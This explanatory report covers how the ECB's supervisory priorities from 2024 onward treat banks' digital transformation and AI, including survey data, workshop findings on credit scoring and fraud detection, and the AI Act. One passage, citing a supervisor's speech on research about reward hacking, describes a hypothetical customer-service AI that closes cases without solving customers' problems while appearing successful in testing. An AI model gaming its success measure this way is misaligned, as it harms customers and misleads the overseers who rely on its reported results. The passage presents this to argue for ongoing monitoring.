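# AI and digital transformation in the ECB's priorities for supervising banks

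## How the ECB sets its priorities, and what it asked of banks for 2024–26

ECB Banking Supervision, the supervisory arm of the European Central Bank (ECB), works with national supervisors in the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM). The SSM started on 4 November 2014, according to the ECB's annual report for 2024. The ECB directly supervises the "significant institutions", a little over 100 banks that qualify by size or importance, while national authorities supervise the smaller ones. Each significant institution has its own Joint Supervisory Team (JST) of ECB and national staff.

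Every year the ECB publishes its supervisory priorities, a three-year plan that sets out which weaknesses in banks it intends to work on. The latest, *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), appeared on 19 November 2026. Digital transformation, meaning a bank's use of digital technology to change its products, processes and business model, entered the list with the 2022–24 cycle. The 2024–26 plan still did not mention artificial intelligence by name, although the ECB already knew that most of the banks it supervised were using it.

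### From a priority to a bank's own programme

The Supervisory Board, the ECB body in charge of banking supervision, sets the priorities after assessing the main risks to banks. It also considers how banks scored in their latest yearly assessment and their progress on earlier priorities. The Board reviews the priorities every year and can change them sooner if risks shift.

Under each broad priority, the ECB names one or more "prioritised vulnerabilities", the specific weaknesses it wants banks to fix. For each vulnerability, it sets a strategic objective for banks to achieve and a work programme setting out how supervisors will get them to do so.

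The plan covers the whole system, so supervisors have to adapt it to each bank. According to a box in the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, each JST judges how much a given risk matters at its own bank and then draws up a Supervisory Examination Programme of all the work planned there. The bank receives this programme at the start of the yearly cycle. Riskier banks get more intense supervision. A bank with modest digital plans and a large stock of bad loans may therefore face very little supervisory work on a digital priority.

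Supervisors have four main tools:

- A thematic review covers most supervised banks. The ECB coordinates it centrally, and its purpose is to gather facts and compare practices.
- A targeted review has similar aims but deals with a narrower set of issues at a smaller sample of banks, which supervisors choose by risk.
- A deep dive is an in-depth analysis of a topic peculiar to one bank, usually because its JST has a specific concern.
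- An on-site inspection takes ECB and national inspectors to the bank's premises, with a fixed scope and period, to examine its risks, controls, business model or governance.

The results of all four can feed into the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), the yearly assessment of each bank's business model, internal governance and risk management, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity and funding. Supervisors give each bank an overall score from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning greater risk to its viability. They can then require extra capital or impose "qualitative" measures, which oblige the bank to correct a problem. In the ECB's *Aggregated results of SREP 2023* (2023), the average score was 2.6, no bank scored 1, and 103 of the 106 banks assessed received qualitative measures. A weak digital strategy can count against a bank in the assessment of its business model or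 governance, and in 2023 supervisors used their work on digitalisation when they assessed business models.

### From a finding to a penalty

A "finding" is a weakness that supervisors have identified, and a "measure" is the remedy they ask for. Supervisors compare banks' practices, judge how material each finding is, and then ask the bank to address it by a deadline they have discussed together. The ECB grades measures from M1, the least severe, to M4, according to the instructions for its online portal. A measure can be an obligation, a recommendation, a condition or a reminder to comply.

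If the bank falls behind, the ECB can adopt a binding decision. If the bank then breaches that decision, the ECB can impose periodic penalty payments or a fine. Periodic penalty payments are meant to end a continuing breach, and the bank must pay them until it fully complies, according to Ugena's slides for a legal conference (2025). They build up daily for at most six months, according to Mondaq's *ECB climate related enforcement*. A fine punishes the breach itself, and the law firm Dillon Eustace's *European Central Bank Pecuniary Charges* (2020) puts the maximum at twice the profit gained or loss avoided, or alternatively 10% of the bank's total annual turnover.

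Climate risk shows how long this can take. Banks had until March 2023 to assess how climate and environmental risks affected them, and several missed the deadline. The ECB said in its annual report for 2023 that it had issued binding decisions to 23 banks. In the 18 most relevant cases, the decisions included periodic penalties if the bank failed to comply. The first climate-related penalty the ECB disclosed came in November 2025, more than two and a half years after the deadline.

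Most findings never reach that stage, but they do accumulate. *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026) reported that significant institutions had around 12,000 open measures by the end of 2025, or about 100 each. During 2025 the ECB had begun to let banks close low-severity measures without further scrutiny, and it planned to review the whole stock from October 2026. A bank therefore has to deal with a finding about digital strategy alongside many others, and how closely supervisors follow it up depends largely on its severity grade.

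The supervisory expectations the ECB publishes for all banks have a weaker legal status than a decision addressed to one bank. In a June 2026 press release, the ECB (2026) stressed that its guides and good practices are non-binding and create no new legal obligations. This matters for digital transformation because published expectations were among the main things the ECB promised in the 2024–26 plan.

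### Priority 3 for 2024–26

The ECB's *SSM supervisory priorities for 2024-2026*, published in December 2023, set out three priorities and seven vulnerabilities. Priority 1 was resilience to economic and geopolitical shocks, and Priority 2 was faster repair of weaknesses in governance and climate risk management. Under Priority 3, the ECB asked banks for further progress in digital transformation and in "operational resilience", the ability to keep critical services running through a disruption.

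One of the two vulnerabilities under Priority 3 was "deficiencies in digital transformation strategies". The ECB wanted banks to develop and carry out sound digital transformation plans, backed by suitable arrangements in business strategy and risk management. Its stated purposes were to make business models more sustainable and to limit the risks of "innovative technologies". Supervisors planned three activities.

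1. Targeted reviews would examine how digital transformation affected a bank's business model and strategy, its governance, and the way it identified and managed risk. JSTs would follow up where they found material deficiencies.
2. Targeted on-site inspections would look at the business model and the IT side of a digital strategy together.
3. The ECB would publish its supervisory expectations and share best practices, which it did in the ECB's *Digitalisation* (2024).

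The other vulnerability concerned IT outsourcing and cyber risk. The ECB planned reviews and inspections, an analysis of banks' outsourcing registers to see where many of them depended on the same suppliers, and a 2024 stress test of how banks would recover from a successful cyberattack. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, after the ECB had drawn up this plan, now covers much of the same ground. It sets rules on how banks manage IT risk, deal with incidents and control their technology suppliers. It also provides for penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers, and for direct EU oversight of the most critical suppliers.

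### Why a supervisor cares about digital investment

In 2023 the ECB's interest in banks' use of new technology was at least as much about profit as about risk. Banks had just reported record profitability, but the improvement came largely from interest margins. As interest rates rose, banks earned more on their loans and were slow to pay more on deposits. Return on equity rose from 6.7% in 2021 to 7.7% in 2022 and 10.0% in the first half of 2023. In 2022 net interest income grew by 14% and fee income by only 3%.

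The cost-to-income ratio divides a bank's operating expenses by its operating income, so a lower figure is better. For the banks under ECB supervision, it fell from 61.2% in 2022 to 57.3% in the second quarter of 2023. Expenses were still rising, by 4% in 2022, but the ratio improved because income rose faster. If income fell by a tenth and costs stayed the same, a bank's ratio would rise from 57.3% to almost 64%. The ECB also found a gap of 22 percentage points between the weakest and the strongest banks.

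The ECB concluded from this that structural weaknesses persisted behind the good results. Inflation was making it harder to contain costs, and a bank under pressure to save might cut its digital projects because they require spending now and bring benefits later. The ECB therefore asked banks to manage the expected rise in expenses "without jeopardising much-needed investment in digital transformation". It expected digitalisation to make banks more competitive, including against rivals from outside banking.

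Elizabeth McCaul, then a member of the Supervisory Board, wrote in *Supervising the future of banking* (2023) that supervisors have an interest in sound digital plans, especially those that make banks more cost-effective, but that it is not their task to defend banks' market shares. According to Banking Day's *Digital transformation strategies in bank supervisor sights*, Andrea Enria, who chaired the Board at the time, said in 2023 that a strong digital strategy had "proven key to restoring profitability at many euro area banks", but that one driven by commercial aims under weak governance "could prove a real problem".

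Enria's first claim is hard to test against what the ECB published that year. The banks mostly could not say what their digital projects had earned or saved.

### What the ECB knew about banks' digital plans

Most of the evidence dates from 2022, when the ECB first collected data across the SSM on digital transformation and financial technology ("fintech"). It surveyed 105 large banks that summer, according to the ECB's *Banks’ digital transformation* (2023). It also talked to consultants, banking associations and technology companies to get a view of the market. The banks assessed themselves in the survey. Their answers varied a good deal, and the ECB said it would need further dialogue with banks to validate them.

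The ECB published the results in February 2023 in *Take-aways from the horizontal assessment of the survey on digital transformation*. A "horizontal" assessment compares banks with each other. Almost all the banks had a digital strategy, though most had only started to develop one in recent years. They wanted to raise revenue through better customer service and cut costs through automation, which 83% of them saw as a key tool. On average, banks put 2.8% of their operating income and 5.2% of their workforce into digital transformation projects in 2021. McCaul gave the budget as 4% of operating costs and called it "still limited".

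The banks' weak point was measuring their digital progress. Half of the sampled banks did not monitor how many customers they had taken on digitally, and only a quarter could quantify their digital sales. About three-fifths of the indicators banks used to track progress concerned customers, and fewer than one in ten concerned costs or revenues. Without such financial measures, a bank will struggle to show its board that an app was worth the money, even if it can report that more people are using it.

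The survey also found that 60% of the banks were already using AI, with more applications in development. This was the ECB's first system-wide figure on AI. The most relevant uses were chatbots, credit scoring (estimating how likely a borrower is to repay) and algorithmic trading. Cloud computing and the software interfaces that connect banks' systems with other companies' apps were both widely used and, on average, mattered more to the business than AI.

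In the 60% figure, a bank with a single chatbot counts as much as one that scores all its loan applicants with AI. The figure is also based on banks' assessments of themselves. They answered months before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the figure almost entirely describes an earlier generation of tools.

The ECB carried out five inspections on digital transformation in 2022 and another five in 2023, when it also conducted targeted reviews at 21 banks. *Digital transformation requires strong governance and steering* (ECB, 2023) describes the 2022 inspections. All five banks inspected that year were key players in their countries and had ambitious digital strategies, but they pursued them in very different ways.

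Inspectors found that many of these banks had no comprehensive, regularly updated analysis of their competitors and customers. Some had used outside estimates in their strategic plans without properly challenging them. Banks often had no formal process for aligning their business, digital and IT strategies. Boards were supposed to steer this work, but strategies and operating plans lacked the appropriate approvals, and progress reports often omitted information a board would need. Several banks were training their board members to oversee the transformation, which the ECB viewed favourably. Some banks reacted to staff shortages only after they had occurred.

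Budgeting was perhaps the most telling problem. Project teams used "agile" methods, which proceed in short steps and allow for delays and changes of plan, but finance departments too often assumed that every milestone would be delivered on time and within budget. The two views diverged, and nobody used the lessons of past overruns in the next financial plan. Most of the banks could justify the savings they expected from each project but struggled to monitor its actual financial effect.

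The ECB acknowledged that five banks are a small sample, and inspectors did not choose them to represent the whole sector. Still, the survey and the inspections both found difficulties with measurement, which banks reported in the survey and inspectors observed directly. This evidence reasonably supports making strategy and steering a priority, but gives much weaker support to the belief that more digital spending would reduce costs.

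### AI without the name

The ECB used this evidence to draw up its 2024–26 plan, but planned no activity specifically on AI. The plan uses the term "innovative technologies" twice, once for the benefits banks might gain and once for the risks they should limit. The ECB cited the data collection but left out the 60% figure. A JST could examine a bank's AI credit scoring as part of a review of its digital strategy, but the work programme did not require this, nor did it include an inventory of such use cases (specific applications of AI in a bank).

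The ECB did not explain the omission. One likely reason is its "technology neutral" policy, under which supervisors judge how a bank chooses and controls its technology but do not favour or discourage any particular technology. AI also had a modest place in banks' business, according to the survey. The law was unsettled too, and during 2023 the ECB was still discussing the AI Act with other European authorities. The Act is an EU regulation that places duties on providers and users of AI according to the risk of the use.

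In March 2023 McCaul described generative AI, which produces text, images or code, as a potential "game changer" for many businesses, and feared that many banks were underestimating the speed of innovation. But the plan that followed nine months later included no activity on generative AI.

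## What the reviews and data collections of 2024 and 2025 found

In July 2024 the ECB published its promised supervisory expectations in a report on digitalisation. The report contains 14 criteria for judging how a bank steers its digital transformation, with examples of good practice from the banks that supervisors had examined. McCaul (2024), in *A key step in assessing SSM banks’ digitalisation journey and related risks*, called it "a key milestone". AI still had only a small part in the report, but over the next 18 months the ECB named AI in its priorities, collected data on it from all significant institutions and questioned 13 banks about their use of it.

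### The criteria of July 2024

The ECB based the criteria on its targeted reviews at 21 banks, the ten inspections of 2022 and 2023, and data that banks reported. The legal basis for the criteria is the general rules on governance and risk management in the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, together with guidelines from the European Banking Authority. The ECB said it might refine the criteria after further reviews.

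On strategy, a bank must first understand how technology is changing its market. It may then decide against a digital strategy, but it should be able to produce records of the board discussions that led to the decision. If it adopts one, the ECB looks for a list of the main projects, the technologies they use and a profit target for each. If the bank cannot set a profit target for a project, it should at least know how the project helps its other plans. The ECB also expects a multi-year budget, a procedure for adjusting it, and financial and non-financial indicators of progress. When a project misses its targets, the bank should use the lessons in its next strategy.

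Some of the good practices deal with the conflict inspectors had seen in 2022 between flexible projects and fixed budgets. One bank had set up "digital labs", small teams each responsible for a business area such as mortgages or cards. If a project overran its planned cost by more than a set percentage, the bank reassessed its scope, timetable and staffing.

Few banks had begun to measure how digital projects affected their profits. One bank calculated a "digital dividend" by comparing the revenue from products sold digitally with the investment and maintenance costs of its digital projects. Another tracked the digital share of its income and estimated the "data/AI value", the economic contribution it expected from its data and AI use cases. Both methods can overstate a project's benefits. A customer who takes out a loan through an app might otherwise have gone to a branch, and the ECB mentions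 no deduction for such sales. The data/AI value is a forecast, so it does not measure what a system has earned.

On governance, the ECB wants clear responsibility for digital projects at the top of the bank, reporting that covers all subsidiaries, and non-executive directors who challenge the executives. The control functions (risk management, compliance and internal audit) should have a strong role when the bank sets its strategy and approves new products. At some banks, these functions could veto a decision. At a few, a separate team assessed the risks of the whole strategy, and compliance staff warned of regulatory problems that later caused delays. Banks should also keep track of the suppliers they depend on, even where the relationship does not legally count as outsourcing.

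The criteria for risk management cover credit, liquidity, market and reputational risk as well as IT. A bank should check that its existing risk models still work when customers change their behaviour, and that it has the data its digital projects need. One bank had worked out how a failed transformation would affect its financial plan. In its scenario, staff left, IT modernisation fell behind, and unstable systems drove customers away.

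The July 2024 report mentions AI only in its examples. Some banks had listed the risks AI might bring or defined indicators for them, and others let employees try out an internal chatbot. The ECB (2025) wrote in its 2026–28 priorities that this report had "revealed a significant increase in the adoption rate of AI", but the text of the report contains no adoption rate. The evidence for an increase comes from the ECB's data collections.

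### AI enters the priorities for 2025–27

In the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2025-27* (2024), published that December, Priority 3 covered only digitalisation. Cyber risk and IT outsourcing, which had also been part of it a year earlier, moved to Priority 1 because the ECB now treated them partly as a consequence of geopolitical tension. The vulnerability was still "deficiencies in digital transformation strategies", but the objective now explicitly included managing the risks of cloud services and AI. The ECB said that the emergence of generative AI and strong increases in banks' use of the technology called for "a structured approach". It also suggested that banks might spend some of their windfall profits from higher interest rates on digitalisation.

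The work programme had only two items, neither of which mentioned AI. Supervisors would carry out targeted activities on how digital business affected banks' strategies and on the risks of innovative technologies, and would continue their inspections of digital transformation. The ECB said that the work would concentrate on "key technologies, use cases and business lines", whereas the earlier reviews had mostly looked at how a bank steered its overall strategy. This was the more important change, because a supervisor can learn much more about AI from one credit-scoring system than from a strategy document.

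### What inspectors found

The July report is evidently based on the targeted reviews listed in the ECB's annual report for 2024. In 2025 the ECB relied more on workshops, including some with 12 banks on digital payments and retail banking.

Inspections of digital transformation continued in both years. Inspectors examined each bank's strategy and how the bank carried it out, including staffing, project management and use of new technologies, and then assessed the financial and other effects. The ECB reports the results under "business model and profitability", which covered 22 inspections in 2024 and 15 in 2025. It does not say how many of these concerned digital transformation.

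According to the ECB, inspectors in 2024 found weaknesses in strategic steering, change management and monitoring. They also found problems with indicators, forecasts, budgets, and the allocation of income and costs. The allocation problems help explain why banks struggle to measure returns. If a bank does not divide the cost of a shared data platform among the projects that use it, it cannot tell which of them pay for themselves. For 2025, the ECB (2026) wrote in its annual report only that the weaknesses were similar to those in previous inspections.

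Inspectors reported much the same problems for four years running, but the published evidence does not show whether banks failed to improve. The ECB sends each bank its own findings and publishes only an anonymised summary, so an outsider cannot tell whether the same banks were still struggling or whether inspectors had moved on to new banks with the same problems. Supervisors also choose banks for targeted reviews by risk, so weaknesses are probably more common in those samples than among significant institutions generally.

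There is less evidence on what boards knew. In its annual report for 2024, the ECB said that 24% of non-executive directors had IT expertise, only slightly more than in previous years, while 88% of board members had experience in banking, finance or economics. A board does not need a majority of IT specialists, but the ECB said in its 2025–27 priorities that some boards lacked IT expertise as a group. Directors who know IT may also know little about AI. The ECB reported that severe findings from IT inspections in 2025 often concerned the board's oversight of IT risk.

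In both years, governance inspections also found serious weaknesses in the independence, resources and scope of banks' control functions. These were general inspections, but an understaffed risk department is unlikely to give a new AI system the scrutiny the ECB wants.

The ECB's yearly assessment of banks was more favourable overall. *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) reports that banks again had strong capital and liquidity, and that the average score improved from 2.6 to 2.5. But it also reports that operational and IT risk still had the worst average scores, and that the score for risk data aggregation and risk reporting did not improve. These results matter for AI because banks build AI systems on the same data and IT.

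### How many banks use AI

The ECB's main source on AI use is its "short-term exercise", a data collection that supplements banks' regular reporting. Once a year it includes questions on digital activities, cooperation with technology companies and use cases. In 2025 the ECB adjusted these questions to better capture new technology and also collected data on generative AI. It used the answers to choose topics and banks for closer study.

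In *AI's impact on banking*, an article in the ECB's Supervision Newsletter, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 107 significant institutions for 2023 with those of 110 for 2024. They reported a strong increase in AI use cases, including credit scoring and fraud detection.

The ECB published these results as percentages in charts, but its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) allows an estimate of the number of banks behind two of the uses. Ten of the workshop banks used AI for credit scoring, and they made up about 67% of all significant institutions that reported such a system in production, which implies a total of about 15 banks. For fraud detection, ten workshop banks made up about 26% of the users, which implies 38 or 39 banks. Out of 110 banks, this would be roughly 14% for credit scoring and 35% for fraud detection.

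Even two years after the 2022 survey, with its figure of 60%, only about one bank in seven seems to have had an AI credit-scoring system in production.

The counts depend on what each bank calls AI. For example, Singh and colleagues point out that it is not yet clear whether logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have used for decades, counts as AI under the AI Act. Two banks with almost identical scorecards could therefore give opposite answers. The ECB measured the change from 2022 to 2023 by comparing its first survey with the short-term exercise, so some of the difference may come from the change of questionnaire.

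### Credit scoring and fraud detection at 13 banks

Between May and August 2025, supervisors held a workshop with each of 13 banks from nine countries. Each workshop lasted three to four hours, and the banks received the questions beforehand. Ten banks used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection, so at least seven used it for both.

The workshops were meant to help supervisors learn, and they led to no findings or measures for individual banks. The ECB stressed that the answers were self-reported and that the results were not a supervisory assessment. Singh and colleagues warned against generalising from such a small sample. All 13 banks already used AI, so they probably had more experience with it than most banks.

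The banks mostly used well-established techniques. For both credit scoring and fraud detection, they relied mainly on models based on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. One common version, gradient boosting, builds many small trees in turn, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Banks used neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple calculations, mainly to detect fraud. None of the banks used generative AI for either purpose. Their reasons for not using it in credit scoring were development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness.

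Banks said that AI had made their credit scoring more accurate and had reduced both losses and false alarms in fraud detection. But they found the benefits difficult to quantify, and Singh and colleagues connected this difficulty with what inspectors had repeatedly found in digital projects.

For some answers, the ECB published how many banks gave them. Not every bank answered every question. The answers on explainability for fraud add up to 11, perhaps because one bank answered for two systems.

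| Question | Credit scoring | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who developed the system? | In-house: 9 | In-house: 7; with a partner: 2; other: 1 |
| Has the bank assessed its dependence on suppliers? | Yes, none material: 3; yes, and manages it: 2; no: 3 | Yes, none material: 4; yes, and manages it: 2; no: 2 |
| Is a human involved? | AI only supports the decision: 4; staff review AI decisions: 1; no: 1; other: 3 | AI only supports the decision: 4; staff review AI decisions: 5 |
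| Can the bank explain the system? | Fully: 6; partly: 3 | Fully: 8; partly: 1; not: 2 |

The answers on suppliers are the most worrying. Most banks had developed their own models, but these often ran on a cloud provider's computers and used outside data or open-source software. Yet three of the eight banks that answered for credit scoring had not assessed their dependence on outside providers. The ECB knew from the registers banks must keep under DORA that they relied on a few cloud companies that would be hard to replace. Some of the workshop banks had taken precautions, such as keeping an internal model alongside external ones in case a supplier failed.

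Human involvement varied between banks. Fraud systems worked in real time and raised alerts for investigators to follow up. In lending, staff usually made the decision with the help of a score, but banks often automated decisions on small retail loans. The ECB found that in some cases the "human in the loop" only explained decisions to customers who asked, which cannot prevent a bad decision.

Banks also had no common understanding of explainability, the ability to say why a model produced a given result. Some could calculate how much each input had contributed to a score, while others could name the main risk drivers but could not describe the decision process in detail. The six banks that called their credit scoring "fully explainable" may therefore have had quite different standards in mind. No bank allowed a model to keep learning after it entered service, so the model used on customers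 was the one staff had tested.

Data quality was a clearer weakness. Banks generally said that their data rules covered AI, but only a few reported applying them effectively and adapting them to AI, which often uses large amounts of less structured data. Singh and colleagues called this critical because bad data inevitably produces unreliable results. They linked it to the ECB's long-running work on banks' risk data. The ECB says this work led to decisions in 2024 that imposed requirements on seven banks.

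Nine of the 13 banks managed AI risk entirely within their existing risk management function, and one had a special unit for it. About half had introduced a policy or committee for AI. The ECB said nobody had yet measured how well these arrangements worked. Few banks had automated validation tools or an explicit fallback procedure in case an AI system failed. Singh and colleagues thought oversight by the control functions might need further development.

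### A worked example: scoring consumer loans

The July 2024 criteria and the workshops provide much of a checklist for AI credit scoring, though the ECB has not published one. In an invented example, a bank wants to replace its old scorecard for consumer loans with a gradient-boosting model. It grants 60,000 loans a year, of which 3% default, at an average loss of €5,000. The developers expect the new model to lower the default rate to 2.5%, which would prevent 300 defaults and save €1.5 million a year. The model costs €2 million to build and €500,000 a year to run, so it should pay for itself in two years.

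**Business case.** Under the July 2024 criteria, the ECB would want to know how the project fits the bank's strategy, what its profit target is and which indicators will show whether it meets that target. The criteria do not cover how the bank will know that the model caused any fall in defaults, but this is also worth asking because defaults fall when the economy improves. Many of the workshop banks kept using their older tools alongside the AI, at least at first, which would allow a comparison.

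**Board approval.** The criteria also cover who is responsible for the project, whether non-executive directors challenged it, and whether risk management and compliance took part in approving it. Directors might usefully ask what happens if the developers are too optimistic, although the ECB does not word the question this way. If the default rate fell only to 2.8%, the bank would save €600,000 a year, or €100,000 after running costs, and the model would take 20 years to pay for itself.

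**Data.** The ECB asks who is responsible for the data, whether the bank can trace them to their source, and whether someone independent has validated them. In the workshops, supervisors also looked at whether banks had adapted their data standards to AI. Neither text raises the familiar credit-scoring problem that a bank knows how its borrowers repaid but not how the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a new model accepts applicants whom the old scorecard would have rejected, the bank has little evidence of how they will repay.

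The bank should review whether its scoring models are still suitable. The ECB considers it good practice not to launch a new product until the validation team has checked its effect on existing models. Questions at the workshops also covered monitoring after launch and a fallback if the model fails. The requirements are stricter if the bank also wants to use the model to calculate its capital requirements. It then needs supervisory approval and is subject to the ECB's guide to internal models, which has covered machine learning since July 2025.

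Supervisors asked the workshop banks whether they could explain how a system reached its decisions. For a rejected applicant, the bank might show that high existing debts and a recent change of job had raised the predicted risk. This explains the score but doesn't show that it was right. The ECB's published account of the workshops does not cover whether the reasons given to customers are the ones that actually affected the model's score.

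The ECB asked whether staff made lending decisions, reviewed them or had no part in them, and noted that some banks involved people more closely in larger or riskier loans. It published nothing on how often staff overruled a model, or whether they were right to. Our invented bank could find out by recording every override and tracking the loans that staff approved against the model's recommendation. If those loans default about as often as the model predicted, staff are adding to the bank's costs without improving its decisions much.

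## Generative AI in the 2026–28 priorities

Claudia Buch, chair of the Supervisory Board, presented the ECB's priorities for 2026–28 on 18 November 2025 in an *Introductory statement* (2025). The ECB had cut its priorities from three in the previous cycle to two: resilience to geopolitical risks and macro-financial uncertainty (Priority 1), and operational resilience and strong IT (Priority 2). Digitalisation, which had been a separate priority for 2025–27, became a "medium to long-term" strategy under Priority 2, with AI at its centre.

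### From a weakness to a strategy

In its two earlier plans, the ECB treated "deficiencies in digital transformation strategies" as a vulnerability that banks were supposed to correct. Digitalisation was not among the five vulnerabilities it named for 2026–28. The new strategy's own objective was for banks that use new technologies, particularly AI, to have strategies that reflect both the opportunities and the risks, with governance and controls strong enough to manage those risks.

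The ECB gave several reasons for focusing on generative AI, which it called a significant leap with a potentially high impact on banks. Cloud storage and the means to develop models had become cheaper and easier to obtain, and competition and the hope of efficiency gains made banks want them more. The ECB expected the risks to become more noticeable as use spread. Its supervisors also needed better ways to assess banks' AI strategies, and it wanted to prepare for possible changes to its supervisory tools.

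The strategy had only two listed activities:

- Supervisors would hold workshops with selected banks to learn how they use generative AI.
- The ECB would cooperate with the European Banking Authority (EBA) and with the "market surveillance authorities", the national bodies that enforce the AI Act.

For operational risk, by contrast, the ECB planned two inspection campaigns, penetration tests, a targeted review, a deep dive into cloud services, and follow-up at banks with known weaknesses. Its new work on AI was mainly research, and it listed no new inspections of digital transformation. But it said that work on past priorities would continue, and a bank with a poor digital strategy could still expect questions from its JST.

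Sharon Donnery, a member of the Supervisory Board, and Mario Quagliariello, the ECB's director of supervisory strategy and risk, explained the change in an ECB blog post in January 2026. Supervisors had so far concentrated on AI applications that clearly affected a bank's safety, such as credit scoring. They would now look at generative AI more broadly, assess how much it mattered for banks' risks, and use the findings to shape their later approach.

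### The workshops of 2026

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the workshops were under way by February (carried by Insurance Journal, 2026). An ECB spokesperson declined to comment. PYMNTS's summary of the report, *European Central Bank Gauges Lenders’ Risks From AI*, adds that the workshops covered business models, governance and risk management.

The ECB does not appear to have published results from these workshops comparable to the slides it released after the 2025 round on credit scoring and fraud detection. Two Supervisory Board members discussed workshops in speeches in February 2026, but both meant the 2025 round.

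Bloomberg's sources also said that the ECB had asked a small number of banks for details of their lending to areas including data centres. This is a separate risk, since a bank can lose money on loans to the AI industry without using AI. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers in November, put AI-related lending at about €62 billion, or 1.2% of banks' committed corporate exposures. The estimate leaves out indirect lending, for example through special purpose vehicles, and lending to some data centres that statisticians classify as real estate. Much of the risk could lie in indirect lending, so the figure is only moderately reassuring.

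### What the adoption figures measure

In February 2026 supervisors said that more than 85% of the banks they supervise used AI in some form. In a speech on 22 September, *Digital innovation* (2026), Buch said that more than 90% used AI tools and 85% used generative AI. There are a little over 100 significant institutions, so roughly 90 were using generative AI. A year earlier, none of the 13 workshop banks had used it for credit scoring or fraud detection.

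These findings are compatible because banks use generative AI for other work. Pedro Machado, a member of the Supervisory Board, named three main areas in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026). IT staff use it to write code, maintain systems and deal with incidents. Lawyers and policy staff use it to review contracts and interpret regulation. It also supports customer service, relationship managers and internal searches for information. Machado concluded that AI had spread from specialist modelling teams into banks' daily operations.

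Like the 60% figure from the 2022 survey, these percentages show how many banks use AI, not how much each bank uses it. They also do not separate minor uses from important ones, or measure savings, errors or losses. Because the share of banks using AI is already close to 100%, it could rise by less than ten percentage points even if every bank doubled its use next year.

Adoption rates also don't show how much autonomy banks give AI. A bank that replaces a writing assistant with an AI agent, which pursues a goal with little human direction, was already counted as a user. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said at the end of September that most current uses in finance involve limited autonomy, but that agents were beginning to take on more discretion, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

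### What "technology-neutral" means

The ECB applies its technology-neutral policy to AI by concentrating on use cases and their risks. "We do not supervise technologies," Machado said.

Suppose a bank buys access to a large language model and uses it to summarise meeting notes, answer customers' questions about fees through a chatbot, and extract loan applicants' incomes from payslips. An error in the notes is a nuisance. A wrong answer about fees can lead to complaints and compensation, and a misread income can lead to a bad loan, or to thousands if the error is systematic. A technology-neutral supervisor would therefore spend most of its time on the payslip extraction, and would ask much the same questions if the bank used older text-recognition software instead.

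The ECB's focus on generative AI fits this principle only partly. The January blog post described a move from applications that matter for a bank's safety to generative AI "more broadly", and so defined the scope of the work by technology. Machado justified this by saying that generative AI creates different dependencies. Banks develop many traditional models themselves, but they often get generative AI from a few large suppliers, run it in the cloud and cannot fully see how it works. That is a sound reason to study generative AI separately, but it does not settle whether the technology needs its own expectations, since banks also depend on outside suppliers for much of their other software.

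In *Encouraging innovation, managing risks*, Patrick Montagner (2026), also a member of the Supervisory Board, gave another reason to look at how the technology behaves. He cited research by the AI company Anthropic on "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on a measure of success without doing the task behind it. For instance, a customer-service system judged by the number of cases it closes might close them without solving the customers' problems, and it would look successful in testing. Montagner concluded that banks cannot rely on checks before launch and must monitor AI for as long as they use it, with people accountable for its decisions.

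### Learning before setting rules

The ECB chose to assess how much generative AI matters for banks before setting expectations specific to AI. The best argument for this order is that the general governance requirements, DORA and the July 2024 criteria already applied to AI. In July 2025 the ECB also published a guide on outsourcing to cloud providers. Another AI document might have repeated much of this material at a time when the ECB was trying to reduce banks' compliance work.

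Detailed rules could also have become outdated quickly. The ECB's workshops in mid-2025 dealt mostly with decision trees, and within about a year Lagarde was discussing AI agents. Controls need to differ by use, too. ECB Watch's *AI Principles*, an independent commentary written after the summer of 2025, pointed out that a credit-scoring system and a customer chatbot pose different risks and that banks have different operating models. It hoped that the ECB would "resist the urge to be too prescriptive".

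Apart from guidance on machine learning in internal models, the same commentary found no detailed ECB policy on AI, only high-level comments and then some general principles in a speech by Machado. ECB officials were saying privately that supervisors would eventually require every bank to have a written AI policy. In the meantime, a bank with good contacts in Frankfurt could start writing one, but others would have to infer from speeches what their JST might ask.

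The ECB had not yet settled its expectations on AI in February 2026, but Machado's speech that month was quite specific. He wanted banks to reflect AI risks in their "risk appetite", the amount and type of risk the board is willing to accept. He also wanted risk management to assess important uses of AI before launch, and managers to receive reports on them afterwards. He criticised banks that split responsibility for AI between IT, data scientists, business departments and control functions without making clear who was accountable.

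On explainability, Machado said that people who use a model's output should understand what drives it, risk managers should be able to challenge it, and auditors should be able to review it independently. In his view, a bank that cannot explain a model in terms that help people make decisions does not control it. This practical test goes further than the workshop banks' descriptions of their systems as "fully explainable", but it is hard to apply to a large language model whose supplier discloses little about it. Machado did not say whether banks should avoid such models for important decisions.

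Banks' public complaints have not centred on a lack of AI rules. The Luxembourg bankers' association (ABBL) told the European Commission in *Digitalisation and innovation* (2026) that structural and regulatory challenges limit banks' ability to expand their innovations. ABBL was commenting on the EU banking sector's competitiveness in general, not on the ECB's approach to AI, but a long new guide would do little to address its complaint.

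Timing is the greater weakness of the ECB's choice. Montagner and Machado both wanted banks to adopt AI prudently before its use became systemic. By September, 85% of supervised banks were using generative AI. Most of this use may be minor, but supervisors need to find out soon whether it is if they are to issue guidance before banks have signed long contracts and rebuilt their processes.

Waiting makes sense for detailed rules on particular uses, but it is harder to defend for basics such as keeping a list of AI systems, naming a person responsible for each, and knowing what to do if one stops working. These would be useful however the technology develops, and few of the 13 workshop banks had an explicit fallback procedure.

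### Where the AI Act meets banking supervision

The AI Act sets binding rules for credit scoring, one of the uses of AI the ECB has studied most closely. It classes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as "high-risk", but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Scoring companies for business loans is also outside this category. A bank can therefore have very different legal duties for two similar models, depending on whether the borrower is a person or a firm.

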